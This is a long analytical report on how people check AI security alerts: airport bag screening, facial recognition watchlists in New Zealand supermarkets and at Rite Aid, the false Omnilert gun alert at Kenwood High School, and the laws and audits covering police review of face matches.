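CASRA puts *p* at 1% to 2% for checkpoints that test their staff with simulated explosives. At those values, only 4% to 8% of the typical detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment. At checkpoints without such tests, almost no alarms would be correct.

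CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of a detector's alarms are right, screeners should send every flagged bag for a search, or the system should do so automatically. This moves the decision from the person looking at the screen to a colleague who can open the bag or test it for traces of explosives. Like an officer who meets the person on a watchlist, the colleague has evidence that the detector lacked. CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags without more staff but impractical to search 20%, so this requires a detector with few false alarms. Newer scanners were already approaching that level in 2021.

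### When the person finds what the machine missed

The clearest example of people making up for a detector's misses comes from a later experiment with the same lead researcher. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave screeners at an international airport up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 images, and analysed the answers of 99 screeners. The simulated detector flagged 75% of the bombs and 7% of the bags without bombs. With its help, screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs and wrongly rejected no more than 7% of harmless bags.

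The detector missed 16 of the 64 bombs. Even if screeners accepted all 48 of its correct alarms, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed. They could do this because they inspected every bag. Guards who wait for alerts would not have the chance to find threats the detector misses.

No group worked without the detector, so the experiment cannot show how much the detector helped. Trained screeners are good at finding complete bombs, and they might have found nearly as many without it.

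The detector's mistakes also affected the search for knives. Screeners had to find guns and knives as well as explosives, but the detector was designed only for explosives. In some bags that contained a knife, it framed a harmless object elsewhere in the bag. Screeners who saw this kind of error had a knife detection rate about eight percentage points lower than those whose false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. Response times did not differ reliably, so the screeners had not just rushed. CCTV alerts might have a similar effect by drawing an operator's attention away from an incident elsewhere on a site, though this experiment did not involve CCTV.

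Experienced staff may gain less from such an aid than beginners. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, giving half of them an imperfect system for detecting guns and knives. The system improved the students' performance but not the screeners'. With only 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit for the screeners. In Ameen and colleagues' experiment, trained participants gained at least as much as untrained ones, but they had only one training session, while the certified screeners had an average of about 16 months' experience.

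### Two rules for combining screeners and software

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, compared inspectors, software and two combinations of them on the same real bags. All five researchers worked for a Beijing company, and most also belonged to a research institute of China's public security ministry. They collected 33,819 X-ray images from a hub airport and the decisions more than 100 inspectors had made at the time. They ran detection software on the images, and an expert judged whether the inspectors and the software had been right.

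The combinations were hypothetical, since the inspectors never saw the software's answers. Under one rule, the airport stops a bag if either the software or the inspector flags it. Under the other, it stops a bag only if both flag it, so inspectors look only at the bags that the software has flagged. The percentages and times in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Banned items found | Harmless bags stopped | Seconds per bag | Bags a person views |
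|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% | 21.2 | 33,819 |
| Software alone | 96.1% | 19.7% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stop if either objects | 100% | 22.6% | 13.0 | 20,579 |
| Stop only if both object | 86.3% | 1.9% | 8.4 | 13,240 |

Huang and colleagues report that the last rule, under which both the inspector and the software must flag a bag, found 96.1% of banned items, but their own counts don't support this. The software correctly flagged 8,288 bags, and inspectors had wrongly cleared 840 of them. Those 840 would get through, so the rule would catch 7,448 of the 8,627 banned items, or 86.3%. The published figure would be right only if inspectors had reversed all 840 decisions after seeing the software's alerts. That seems unlikely, given the screeners who ignored half of the correct alarms for bare explosives.

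The 100% figure is also too high, because the researchers' categories omit banned items that both the inspector and the software missed. If their errors were independent, about 38 such items (339 × 840 / 7,448) would have gone uncounted. The true rate would then be about 99.6%, or lower if both tended to miss the same items.

Stopping a bag when either the inspector or the software flags it finds the most banned items but also stops more than a fifth of harmless bags. Requiring both to flag it stops very few harmless bags and saves the most work, but finds fewer banned items than inspectors or software alone. Under this second rule, no inspector would look at a bag the software had cleared, even if it held a knife. That is a danger because the software handled rare items such as knives much worse than common ones such as power banks, which made up 82% of the inspectors' rejections.

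The time savings are also estimates. Huang and colleagues seem to have multiplied the number of bags left for inspectors by the 21.2 seconds each bag took in normal operation. That figure is the total running time divided by the number of bags, so it may include time spent waiting for the next bag. They also divided the total time by the number of decisions instead of the number of bags, which gave 8.1 and 6.0 seconds rather than the 13.0 and 8.4 in the table.

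### A fair test for guards

To show that guards and AI do better together than separately, a trial would need to compare guards alone, AI alone, and the two together at comparable sites. Without the AI-only sites, the trial could find that pairing guards with AI improved results even if the guards added nothing. AI alone is a realistic alternative. Security Management describes a Verkada system that can tell an intruder to leave, compose a more specific warning if the person stays, and then notify the police without waiting for a human decision.

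The sites with and without AI should also have equal budgets. If the AI costs as much as another guard, the sites without it should get another guard or training worth the same amount. In Ameen and colleagues' experiment, training helped more than the software did.

Researchers would have to count the incidents that everyone missed, which normal operation doesn't record. Airports get around this by sending testers through checkpoints with hidden prohibited items and by inserting images of threats into X-rays of real bags. In a trial of guards, researchers could stage break-ins and medical emergencies without telling the staff when. They should report false alarms as well as incidents caught, because any system can catch more by raising more alerts. They should also record what guards did when they arrived, including how often the guards confronted someone who had done nothing wrong.

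Speed matters only from the start of an incident to the arrival of someone who can help:

response time = detection + checking + passing on the message + travel

Ameen and colleagues' participants saved one or two seconds on detection, which would hardly matter to a guard five minutes' walk away. At the Louvre, the private guards lost more than two minutes because the message lacked a location. An AI system that detects an incident sooner could even lengthen the total response time if staff have to check the incident on a screen before they set off.

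The financial case has similar gaps. According to figures Stauch cites, over 95% of US alarm activations are false, and false alarms cost Gastonia, North Carolina, over $850,000 in 2021. Someone checking the video before calling the police could avoid much of this waste, but wouldn't necessarily need AI to do so. Cities also bear many of the costs, so a business saves money only if its city charges for false alarms or refuses to respond to unverified alarms. Stauch gives no price for the cameras, software and remote team that would replace the old system.

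False alerts also take up guards' time. Suppose a site has 50 cameras, each camera produces one false alert a day, and each alert takes two minutes to check. One guard could manage the resulting 100 minutes of work a day. But if the site has one real incident a week, the guard will see 350 false alerts for every real one. Airport screeners ignored many correct alarms when about a third of all alarms were right, and here fewer than one in 300 would be. A trial would therefore need to last long enough for guards to learn how often the alerts are wrong. A demonstration in the first week would measure how guards respond before they have learned to ignore the alerts.

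## Running AI alerts with staff on site: supermarkets, pharmacies and schools

Shops and schools gave their staff AI alerts to act on without waiting for such a trial. The best-documented example is Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand company that franchises more than 300 supermarkets. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, 25 of them used live facial recognition to spot people who had previously been violent or abusive there, or had stolen from them. The country's Privacy Commissioner had recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it, which examined how staff handled the alerts.

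### Two staff members for every match

Each supermarket compares the face of everyone who walks in with its own watchlist, which it doesn't share with other branches. If a face scores above the threshold, the system alerts trained staff. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that two of them must verify the match before anyone acts. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the cameras made about 226 million scans during the trial, including repeat scans of the same people. These scans produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

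The other 534 alerts, or 31%, were presumably wrong, compared with 0.6% for London's police cameras in 2026. But the supermarkets had fewer such alerts per scan, about one in 420,000, compared with one per 270,000 faces for the London police. Their share of wrong alerts was higher because, as in Essex, far fewer listed people walked past the cameras. One scan in 187,000 led to a confirmed match, compared with about one in 1,600 in London.

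The trial also shows that a similarity score can be misleading. The system originally raised an alert at a score of 90%, a setting the company calls an "accuracy level". If the score had been the probability of a correct match, no more than 10% of the alerts should have been wrong. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives the current threshold as 93%, slightly above the 92.5% that the Commissioner recommended.

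Staff approached nine people after misidentifying them and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong, the check stopped about 98% of the wrong alerts before anyone spoke to a customer. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, who worked alone, caught a smaller share. The second verifier probably helped, and a loose threshold also flags more strangers who don't look much like the person on the list. But 98% is an upper limit, because a mistake is counted only if somebody discovers it, and a customer wrongly asked to leave may go without disputing it.

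When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island first reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff had established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* counts all five as mistakes, which is one for every 175 of the 875 times staff approached somebody. Nine mistakes in the same number of approaches would be about one in 97.

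Nobody knows whether the errors fell more heavily on Māori or Pacific customers. The Commissioner noted that the software came from overseas and had not been tested on New Zealand's population, according to B2B News' *Foodstuffs' live facial recognition trial successful but with privacy concerns* (2025). Nine cases are too few to reveal a difference. Several hundred rejected alerts would be a much better sample, but under the company's current rules the system deletes their pictures at midnight.

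### How much harm the alerts prevented

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harm by 16%, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. Serious harm means assaults, verbal abuse and disorderly conduct. The estimate depends on a subtraction:

incidents avoided = incidents expected without the cameras − incidents recorded with them

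Nobody can observe the first number, so the evaluators had to predict it. The company's general counsel, Julian Benefield, told RNZ (2024) that the evaluators had looked at changes in harmful behaviour over the trial period. A before-and-after comparison alone would be unreliable, because crime in these shops varies a lot. Recorded retail crime across all the company's shops fell 8% from one quarter to the next during the trial, but in July to September it was 41% higher than a year earlier. The company listed the 8% fall among the trial's early results, although fewer than one in ten of its shops had the cameras.

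The estimated number of incidents avoided has also changed, from an early figure of 130 to about 100 and then about 115. If 115 incidents is a 16% reduction, the evaluators expected about 720 serious incidents and the shops recorded about 605, or 24 each. Numbers this small vary by chance. If incidents happen independently and the prediction rests on about as many incidents as the trial recorded, a rough 95% range for the reduction is 6% to 25%. The true range is probably wider, because one person can cause several incidents. The cameras probably reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

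Scarlatti has since extended its estimate to the beginning of July 2026. It now puts the reduction at 13% for serious harm, 23% for shoplifting and 31% for people breaching a ban, with about 369 serious incidents avoided. More months of data reduce the role of chance, but they wouldn't correct a flaw in the comparison. If the shops with cameras also hired more guards, for example, the estimate would include the guards' effect as well as the cameras'. The shops also record their own incidents, and their staff know whether the cameras are running, which could affect what they record.

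BusinessDesk's *Foodstuffs' facial recognition trial reduces harm incidents by 16%* reports that Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders before anything happened. That would mean staff prevented 50 to 60 incidents, or one for every 20 to 25 of the 1,208 confirmed matches. The other half may come from deterrence, because large signs at the entrances announce the cameras. The trial tested cameras, signs and staff together, so it cannot show whether an extra guard would have prevented as much harm for the same money.

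The Commissioner found in June 2025 that the trial had complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. He considered scanning every customer highly intrusive but concluded that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The finding covers only the trial, and the company had to make further improvements before it could use the system permanently or in more shops. Warner, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, stresses that the finding is "not a green light" for other retailers. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, reads the same inquiry report as evidence of serious problems. Both readings are defensible because the software was often wrong, but the staff usually noticed.

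### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 with few of these safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled, so the faults described here are FTC allegations that no court tested at trial.

Rite Aid's trouble began with its watchlist. The company collected tens of thousands of pictures of people it suspected of crimes in its shops, according to Progressive Grocer. Many were of low quality, and they came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. A bad picture does more harm on a watchlist than in a retrospective search, because the system compares it with every customer, every day. As a hypothetical example, if a blurred picture falsely matches one customer in 10,000 and a shop has 1,000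 customers a day, that picture causes a false alert every ten days on average for as long as it stays on the list. A hundred such pictures cause ten false alerts a day.

The employees who received the alerts had little reason to doubt them. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not adequately train them or warn them that the technology could produce false positives. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match", and company policy required them to do so, but nobody enforced the policy. The company also did not track how often matches were wrong or what employees did about them, so it could not tell which pictures, shops or cameras were causing the errors.

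Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. Employees acted on them by following customers around the shops, confronting them and telling some to leave, and in one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Rite Aid used the technology mainly in areas where most residents were not white, and that false positives were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

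FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) announced a settlement that bars Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. After that, the company must set up a monitoring programme before it uses such a system, according to Inside Privacy. The FTC relied on a general ban on unfair business practices and on a data security order that Rite Aid had accepted in 2010, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), so it did not need a special law on facial recognition to bring the case.

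The New Zealand supermarkets' better record must come partly from the software, which improved greatly between 2012 and 2024, as well as from their procedures. But better software would not have corrected Rite Aid's failure to tell its employees that an alert could be wrong.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Armed police came to Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, even though reviewers had correctly judged an AI alert to be false. The county's schools use Omnilert, a product that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had a packet of crisps and was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice.

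This timeline follows Baltimore County Public Schools' official *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The number of recipients comes from an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, reported in The Baltimore Banner. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
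| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to five school officials and ten police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

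A reviewer at Omnilert had already checked the image and passed it on within seconds. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, a company spokesperson maintains that the image closely resembled a gun. At least six people saw it before the police arrived, and the three responsible for deciding rejected it within two minutes. Officers with guns drawn then handcuffed Allen and, according to the lawsuit, his three friends. They found no weapon.

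The principal told the Inspector General that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The Inspector General's report suggests that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the later message. That explanation is weaker if, as the students allege, she first opened the alert more than ten minutes after it was cancelled, because both messages would already have been on her phone. The students' lawyer claims that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has yet decided which account is right. Either way, a large "cancelled" notice across the picture would have made the mistake much harder to make.

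The district had sent her the alert only "for awareness", because principals had no part in deciding whether it was real. It is unreasonable to send someone responsible for a school a picture of a student apparently holding a gun and expect her not to want to act on it. She also may not have known whom to ask. The district told investigators that it had trained its principals in person, but it produced no attendance records.

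The warning also became more certain as it was passed on. The principal's message said the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, but the officers who arrived were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The county police could have corrected this, because ten of their staff had received the alert and a police officer was one of the three people who cancelled it. But the school's officer phoned the local station, as he would for any call after school hours, and nobody passed the cancellation on to the station.

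The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software, which looks for objects and takes no account of who is holding them. That finding does not cover the people who acted on the alert, and Allen's grandfather questions whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white.

Raising Omnilert's threshold would reduce false alarms but could miss real guns. In January 2025, Omnilert's software failed to detect a gun that a student carried into Antioch High School in Nashville before a fatal shooting. A survivor is suing the company, according to Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. Cameras cannot detect hidden guns, so schools that buy such software still need other ways to find weapons. The Baltimore County district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in every school as one part of its approach to safety (*Baltimore School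 District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

### A working procedure for a site

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for handling these alerts, but the three cases suggest what one should contain.

In the New Zealand supermarkets, two authorised employees must confirm that a person meets the written criteria and that the picture is good enough before adding them to the watchlist. They may not add anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. Entries expire after three months for accomplices and no more than two years for offenders, and staff review the list every quarter and remove pictures that cause too many false alerts. Foodstuffs' sister company in the South Island, which began its own trial in October 2025, also leaves teenagers off its list, even though it considers them the worst repeat offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases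 privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. Excluding them is still sensible, since a wrong accusation could do a child lasting harm.

Two people should also verify each match, and each should record an answer before learning the other's. Foodstuffs' published rules do not require separate answers, and without them the second person may add little protection. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes. If both people had to agree, two such volunteers would accept about 4% if they decided independently, but still 21% if the second always followed the first. Independent checks also lose more genuine matches, because two people who each recognise 67% of them would both recognise only 45%. A supermarket can accept that loss more easily than a school looking for guns, where a single reviewer's "yes" should be enough to call for help.

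In the supermarkets, hired guards may help with the response once two authorised employees have confirmed a match. A guard in that position has not necessarily seen the evidence, so the message matters. It should include both pictures, the reason the person is on the list and the response the guard may use. It should also make clear that the match could be wrong. "Offender in aisle four" leaves out everything the guard would need to notice a mistake. The response can then depend on what staff know:

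| What staff know | What they may do |
|---|---|
| The system has raised an alert | Compare the pictures, without approaching or following anyone |
| Two people have confirmed the match | Speak to the customer, explain why and listen for signs of a mistake |
| The customer's name or a document confirms it | Enforce the ban or warning on record |
| The customer looks different, or staff are unsure | Apologise, end the conversation and record a possible misidentification |
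| Someone sees violence or a weapon | Call the police and protect people nearby, whatever the software shows |

A possible gun needs a separate rule, because nobody can safely walk up to the person and ask about it. If reviewers cannot tell what an object is within a fixed time, such as two minutes, they should call the police themselves. They should describe it as an object on camera that nobody has confirmed to be a gun, and the dispatcher should give officers both the image and that description.

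Only people who have to act on the original alert should receive it. The Inspector General recommended that the Baltimore County district reconsider how many people get alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. A site could also give each alert a number and a single page showing its current status. Reviewers would cancel the alert on that page, every recipient would have to acknowledge the cancellation, and a dispatcher would check the number before sending anyone. At Kenwood, 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, which was ample time for such a check to work.

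Omnilert concluded that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. That rule needs an exception for new evidence, because reviewers can mistakenly cancel an alert that shows a real threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that one alert in 100 shows a real threat, and that reviewers wrongly cancel 5% of the real threats and correctly cancel 99% of the rest. About one cancelled alert in 2,000 would then show a real threat, and the county has had thousands of alerts since 2023. Someone with new evidence, such as a witness who saw a gun, must therefore be able to call the reviewers to reopen an alert, or call the police directly in an emergency. The exception would not have applied to the Kenwood principal, who had only the picture that the reviewers had already rejected.

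A wrongly flagged customer needs a way to complain that does not assume they are on the list. To ask for removal from a Foodstuffs watchlist, a person must give the date, time and place of the incident and describe what happened. An innocent lookalike knows none of this and has no entry to remove. Foodstuffs also has a separate process for misidentifications, with the option of resolving the matter according to Māori custom. Staff at any site could give the customer a card with the alert number and the name of a manager who was not involved.

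The log should record the score, each verifier's name and answer, the times of the alert and any cancellation, what staff did, and how the incident ended. Foodstuffs keeps the alert details for three years but not the camera picture. This protects customers' privacy, but a complainant can't then prove that the faces looked different. Deleting the picture by default but keeping it if the person asks would be a fair compromise.

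### How many alerts a team can check

During the New Zealand trial, each supermarket averaged one alert every three days, so staff had time to check each one carefully. Lack of practice was more likely to be a problem. Scanners that look for weapons at the doors of 27 high schools in the city of Baltimore produce far more alerts. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, students make 14,000 entries each morning and about 30% trigger an alert, nearly always because of something like a laptop or a drink can. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or about 156 per school. The scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

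Suppose, for illustration, that a school has two people checking bags, each check takes one minute and everyone arrives within 45 minutes. The staff can check 90 students in that time, leaving 66 in the queue when lessons start. To keep up, they would have to cut each check to about 35 seconds or let some students in unchecked. The school would need four people at the door to keep the full minute for each check.

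Camera alerts spread over a shift cause the same problem, but less visibly. In a hypothetical example, two verifiers work an eight-hour shift, and each can spend two hours of it on alerts. A proper check takes each of them three minutes, and two alerts per shift are real.

| Alerts per shift | Share false | Time each verifier needs | Time available per check | Chance of another alert during a check |
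|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 6% |
| 40 | 95% | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 22% |
| 80 | 97.5% | 4 hours | 90 seconds | 39% |
| 240 | 99% | 12 hours | 30 seconds | 78% |

The last column assumes that alerts arrive at random. Above 40 alerts, the verifiers have to shorten their checks or neglect their other duties. They will probably start hurrying before that, because more than one check in five already overlaps with a new alert by that point. They may get bored even earlier. At 40 alerts, 95% are false, and airport screeners tended to follow alarms about as often as the alarms were right.

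A manager can respond by adding verifiers, removing bad pictures or cameras that cause many false alerts, or raising the threshold. Adding verifiers restores the time for each check but doesn't reduce the share of alerts that are false. The other measures do both, though a higher threshold may miss some real incidents.

The students' lawyer puts the number of false alerts across the county at 12 a day. At two minutes each, a central team could review them in under half an hour, so overload does not explain what happened at Kenwood. At other sites, managers can use the log to see when checks are becoming cursory. If the typical check drops from three minutes to 20 seconds as alerts increase, or if verifiers start to confirm test alerts that managers know to be false, the team has more alerts than it can properly review.

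## Legal duties to review matches, and audits of whether police do

Shops and schools mostly design their own checks on alerts, unless a regulator steps in, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Rite Aid. Laws increasingly require police to check matches. These laws mostly regulate who reviews a match and what police may do based on it, and rarely set a standard for how many mistakes the reviewer must catch.

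### The reviewer's job under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out this duty in unusual detail. It classifies remote biometric identification, including live cameras and retrospective searches, as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Another article requires police forces and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

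For biometric identification, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The checks need to be separate because a second person who simply follows the first adds no protection. The UK government describes a two-stage check for England and Wales, where the Act does not apply. Its two stages are not separate in this sense, because the second person knows the first person's answer.

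The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A shop could therefore need a second person to check a match before its staff act on it, while a police officer with the power to arrest might not. There is a reasonable case for the exception on the street, where a suspect can disappear while a colleague checks the match. The case is much weaker for a retrospective search, since an investigator can usually wait an hour for the second check.

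The duty concerning automation bias is also of limited use. In the Kent experiments, wrong labels misled students even though they knew some were wrong, so awareness is a poor defence. The Act requires developers to declare their systems' accuracy but sets no equivalent test for the people who check the results.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass a law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. London's deployments at crime hotspots, with watchlists of more than 15,000 people, would probably not qualify.

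Retrospective searches for a suspect need similar approval within 48 hours. Police do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime, an exemption that covers most searches that start with a CCTV still. For both live and retrospective use, the Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that is based solely on the system's output. It does not define what other evidence police need, so a line-up might be enough.

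Only part of this is in force. The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 and the rules on retrospective searches were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The original Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In the meantime, police in the EU must follow a 2016 directive on police data. It forbids solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law allows them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

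### British and American rules

British data protection law has a similar restriction. A 2025 amendment defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An officer's glance at two photographs is meaningful involvement only if the officer would have rejected a bad match, which a signature on a form cannot show.

Britain has no comprehensive statute on police facial recognition, but the government plans one. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promise specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use the technology. A new independent body would take over the work of the existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. Enforcement would be the largest change, because the existing overseers rely heavily on recommendations.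 The government also wants the rules for police to be consistent with those for private companies.

American rules vary by state and city. Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, and defines this as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. It also requires agencies to test the software in operational conditions before using it for such decisions. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a match can support an arrest only alongside additional, independently obtained evidence. Detroit's settlement bars warrants based only on a match and a line-up. The city also limits searches to suspected violent crimes and home invasions, according to Biometric Update.

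New York City regulates how police document their use of facial recognition. Its police department must publish its policy on each surveillance technology, and NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes human review of the candidates a search returns. The department had to remove the draft's statement that facial recognition software does not use artificial intelligence, after members of the public pointed out that the term has no standard definition. A 2025 city law adds annual audits and requires police to keep both the original and any altered version of a probe image.

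A trained reviewer who accepts every match would satisfy Washington's rule. Maryland's rule could still protect the suspect, because the detective would need other evidence. It is also easier for a court to apply, since a judge can look for that evidence in the case file but cannot see how carefully a reviewer examined a face.

### What inspectors found in England and Wales

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police in England and Wales, published its findings on retrospective searches in November 2026. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches.

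Inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied so heavily on the software that it "led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Inspectors could not establish with certainty whether bias in the database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests, probably partly because poor records often left forces unable to tell what their searches had achieved.

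Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their records of these searches. LBC gives figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which account for all 43 forces in England and Wales:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the Police National Database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

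Only 12 forces (28%) are therefore known to have met the minimum. Some of the 22 may have done the audits and failed to report them, but nobody outside those forces can tell.

A small force that complied fully would still learn little from its audit. In the year to March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 search requests each and several made fewer than 1,000. If the 1% covers all requests, the largest forces would examine at least 250 files and the smallest fewer than ten. If officers skipped corroboration in one case in 20, an auditor who checked ten random files would find no such cases about 60% of the time, while one who checked 250 would almost certainly find some. A fixed minimum number of files would suit small forces better than a percentage.

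The Home Office's survey of Police National Database users, published at the same time as the inspection, found gaps in their training and legal knowledge. Only 13% of eligible users (779 people) responded, and they may know or care more about the subject than those who did not. Investigating officers could well know less than the database's operators, because HMICFRS found that guidance and training were mostly for the operators.

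Big Brother Watch stresses another of the inspectorate's findings, that forces do not record how they use the technology, so people could become suspects without a documented reason. The group also points to officers who treated the system's scores as entirely accurate, though its spokesperson wrongly calls the output a "probability score".

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. By mid-2027, every force should have a policy on retrospective searches and the College of Policing should have reviewed its training. By the end of that year, forces should be collecting the data needed to judge whether the searches work.

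### Data protection audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has audited several police forces with their consent. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces in the first five audits generally had a documented legal basis and procedures for reporting data breaches, but that their compliance was inconsistent. The ICO made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined staff responsibilities.

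The Metropolitan Police did better overall. The ICO rated it "reasonable" for both live and retrospective use, and made 11 recommendations on live use and 18 on retrospective use. Biometric Update reports that all three urgent recommendations concerned retrospective searches. The force's data protection officer appeared "detached" from the oversight of these searches, and the auditors could not confirm that investigators were deleting probe images on time. For the live cameras, the force did not give staff refresher training or officially record who had completed the original course.

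In the first five audits, auditors reviewed policies and records, conducted interviews and saw demonstrations of the technology. These methods can establish that a force has a procedure for checking matches and that staff can describe it, but not how often staff accept a match to the wrong person. Measuring that requires matches for which the auditor knows the right answer. A force rated "reasonable" could therefore be reviewing matches very well or very poorly.

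### Missing reviews in New York

New York's audit came closer to examining the reviews themselves. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the police department's inspector general to investigate breaches of the department's facial recognition policy (*Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general's office reported on 17 November 2026 that the department had largely complied with the city's surveillance law but had violated some of its own policies.

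The NYPD's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. Policy requires a second reviewer and a supervisor to approve candidates before an investigator receives them. But about 33% of the searches that the department's separate Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. That percentage does not cover the Facial Identification Section's 26,000 analyses. The inspector general accepted that the written requirement was ambiguous, so some staff may not have known they were breaking it.

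Investigators also could not easily check the second reviewer's work, because units permitted to run searches failed to document it. A missing record may mean that nobody did the review or only that nobody wrote it down, and a wrongfully arrested suspect's lawyer would have no way to find out which.

Searches by outside agencies had even weaker controls. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the department approved 98 requests for searches by the federal agency Customs and Border Protection. The department's records contain no refusals and little explanation of the approvals. In a separate case, a police investigator got a fire department official to use Clearview AI, a commercial face search engine, to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator. A judge found that this clearly broke police policy.

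The inspector general also found image-editing tools that policy does not allow, including a paintbrush. Officials acknowledged that some former members of the Facial Identification Section had edited images extensively, which supports Garvie's 2019 account, but said current staff do not. The department has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and a central case system, which should make the next audit easier.

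A supervisor's approval is of little use if the supervisor approves everything, and the New York police department has had this problem with its audits of stops and searches. A court-appointed monitor found that only 69% of frisks and 62% of searches by the department's specialised street units were lawful. According to ABC Color's *Unidades de Policía de Nueva York realizan detenciones inconstitucionales, según informe* (2026), Legal Aid and another rights group said that the department's own audits had routinely approved stops, frisks and searches that the monitor later judged unconstitutional. Face matching is a different task, but the case is a reason to have someone outside the chain of command check a sample of approvals.

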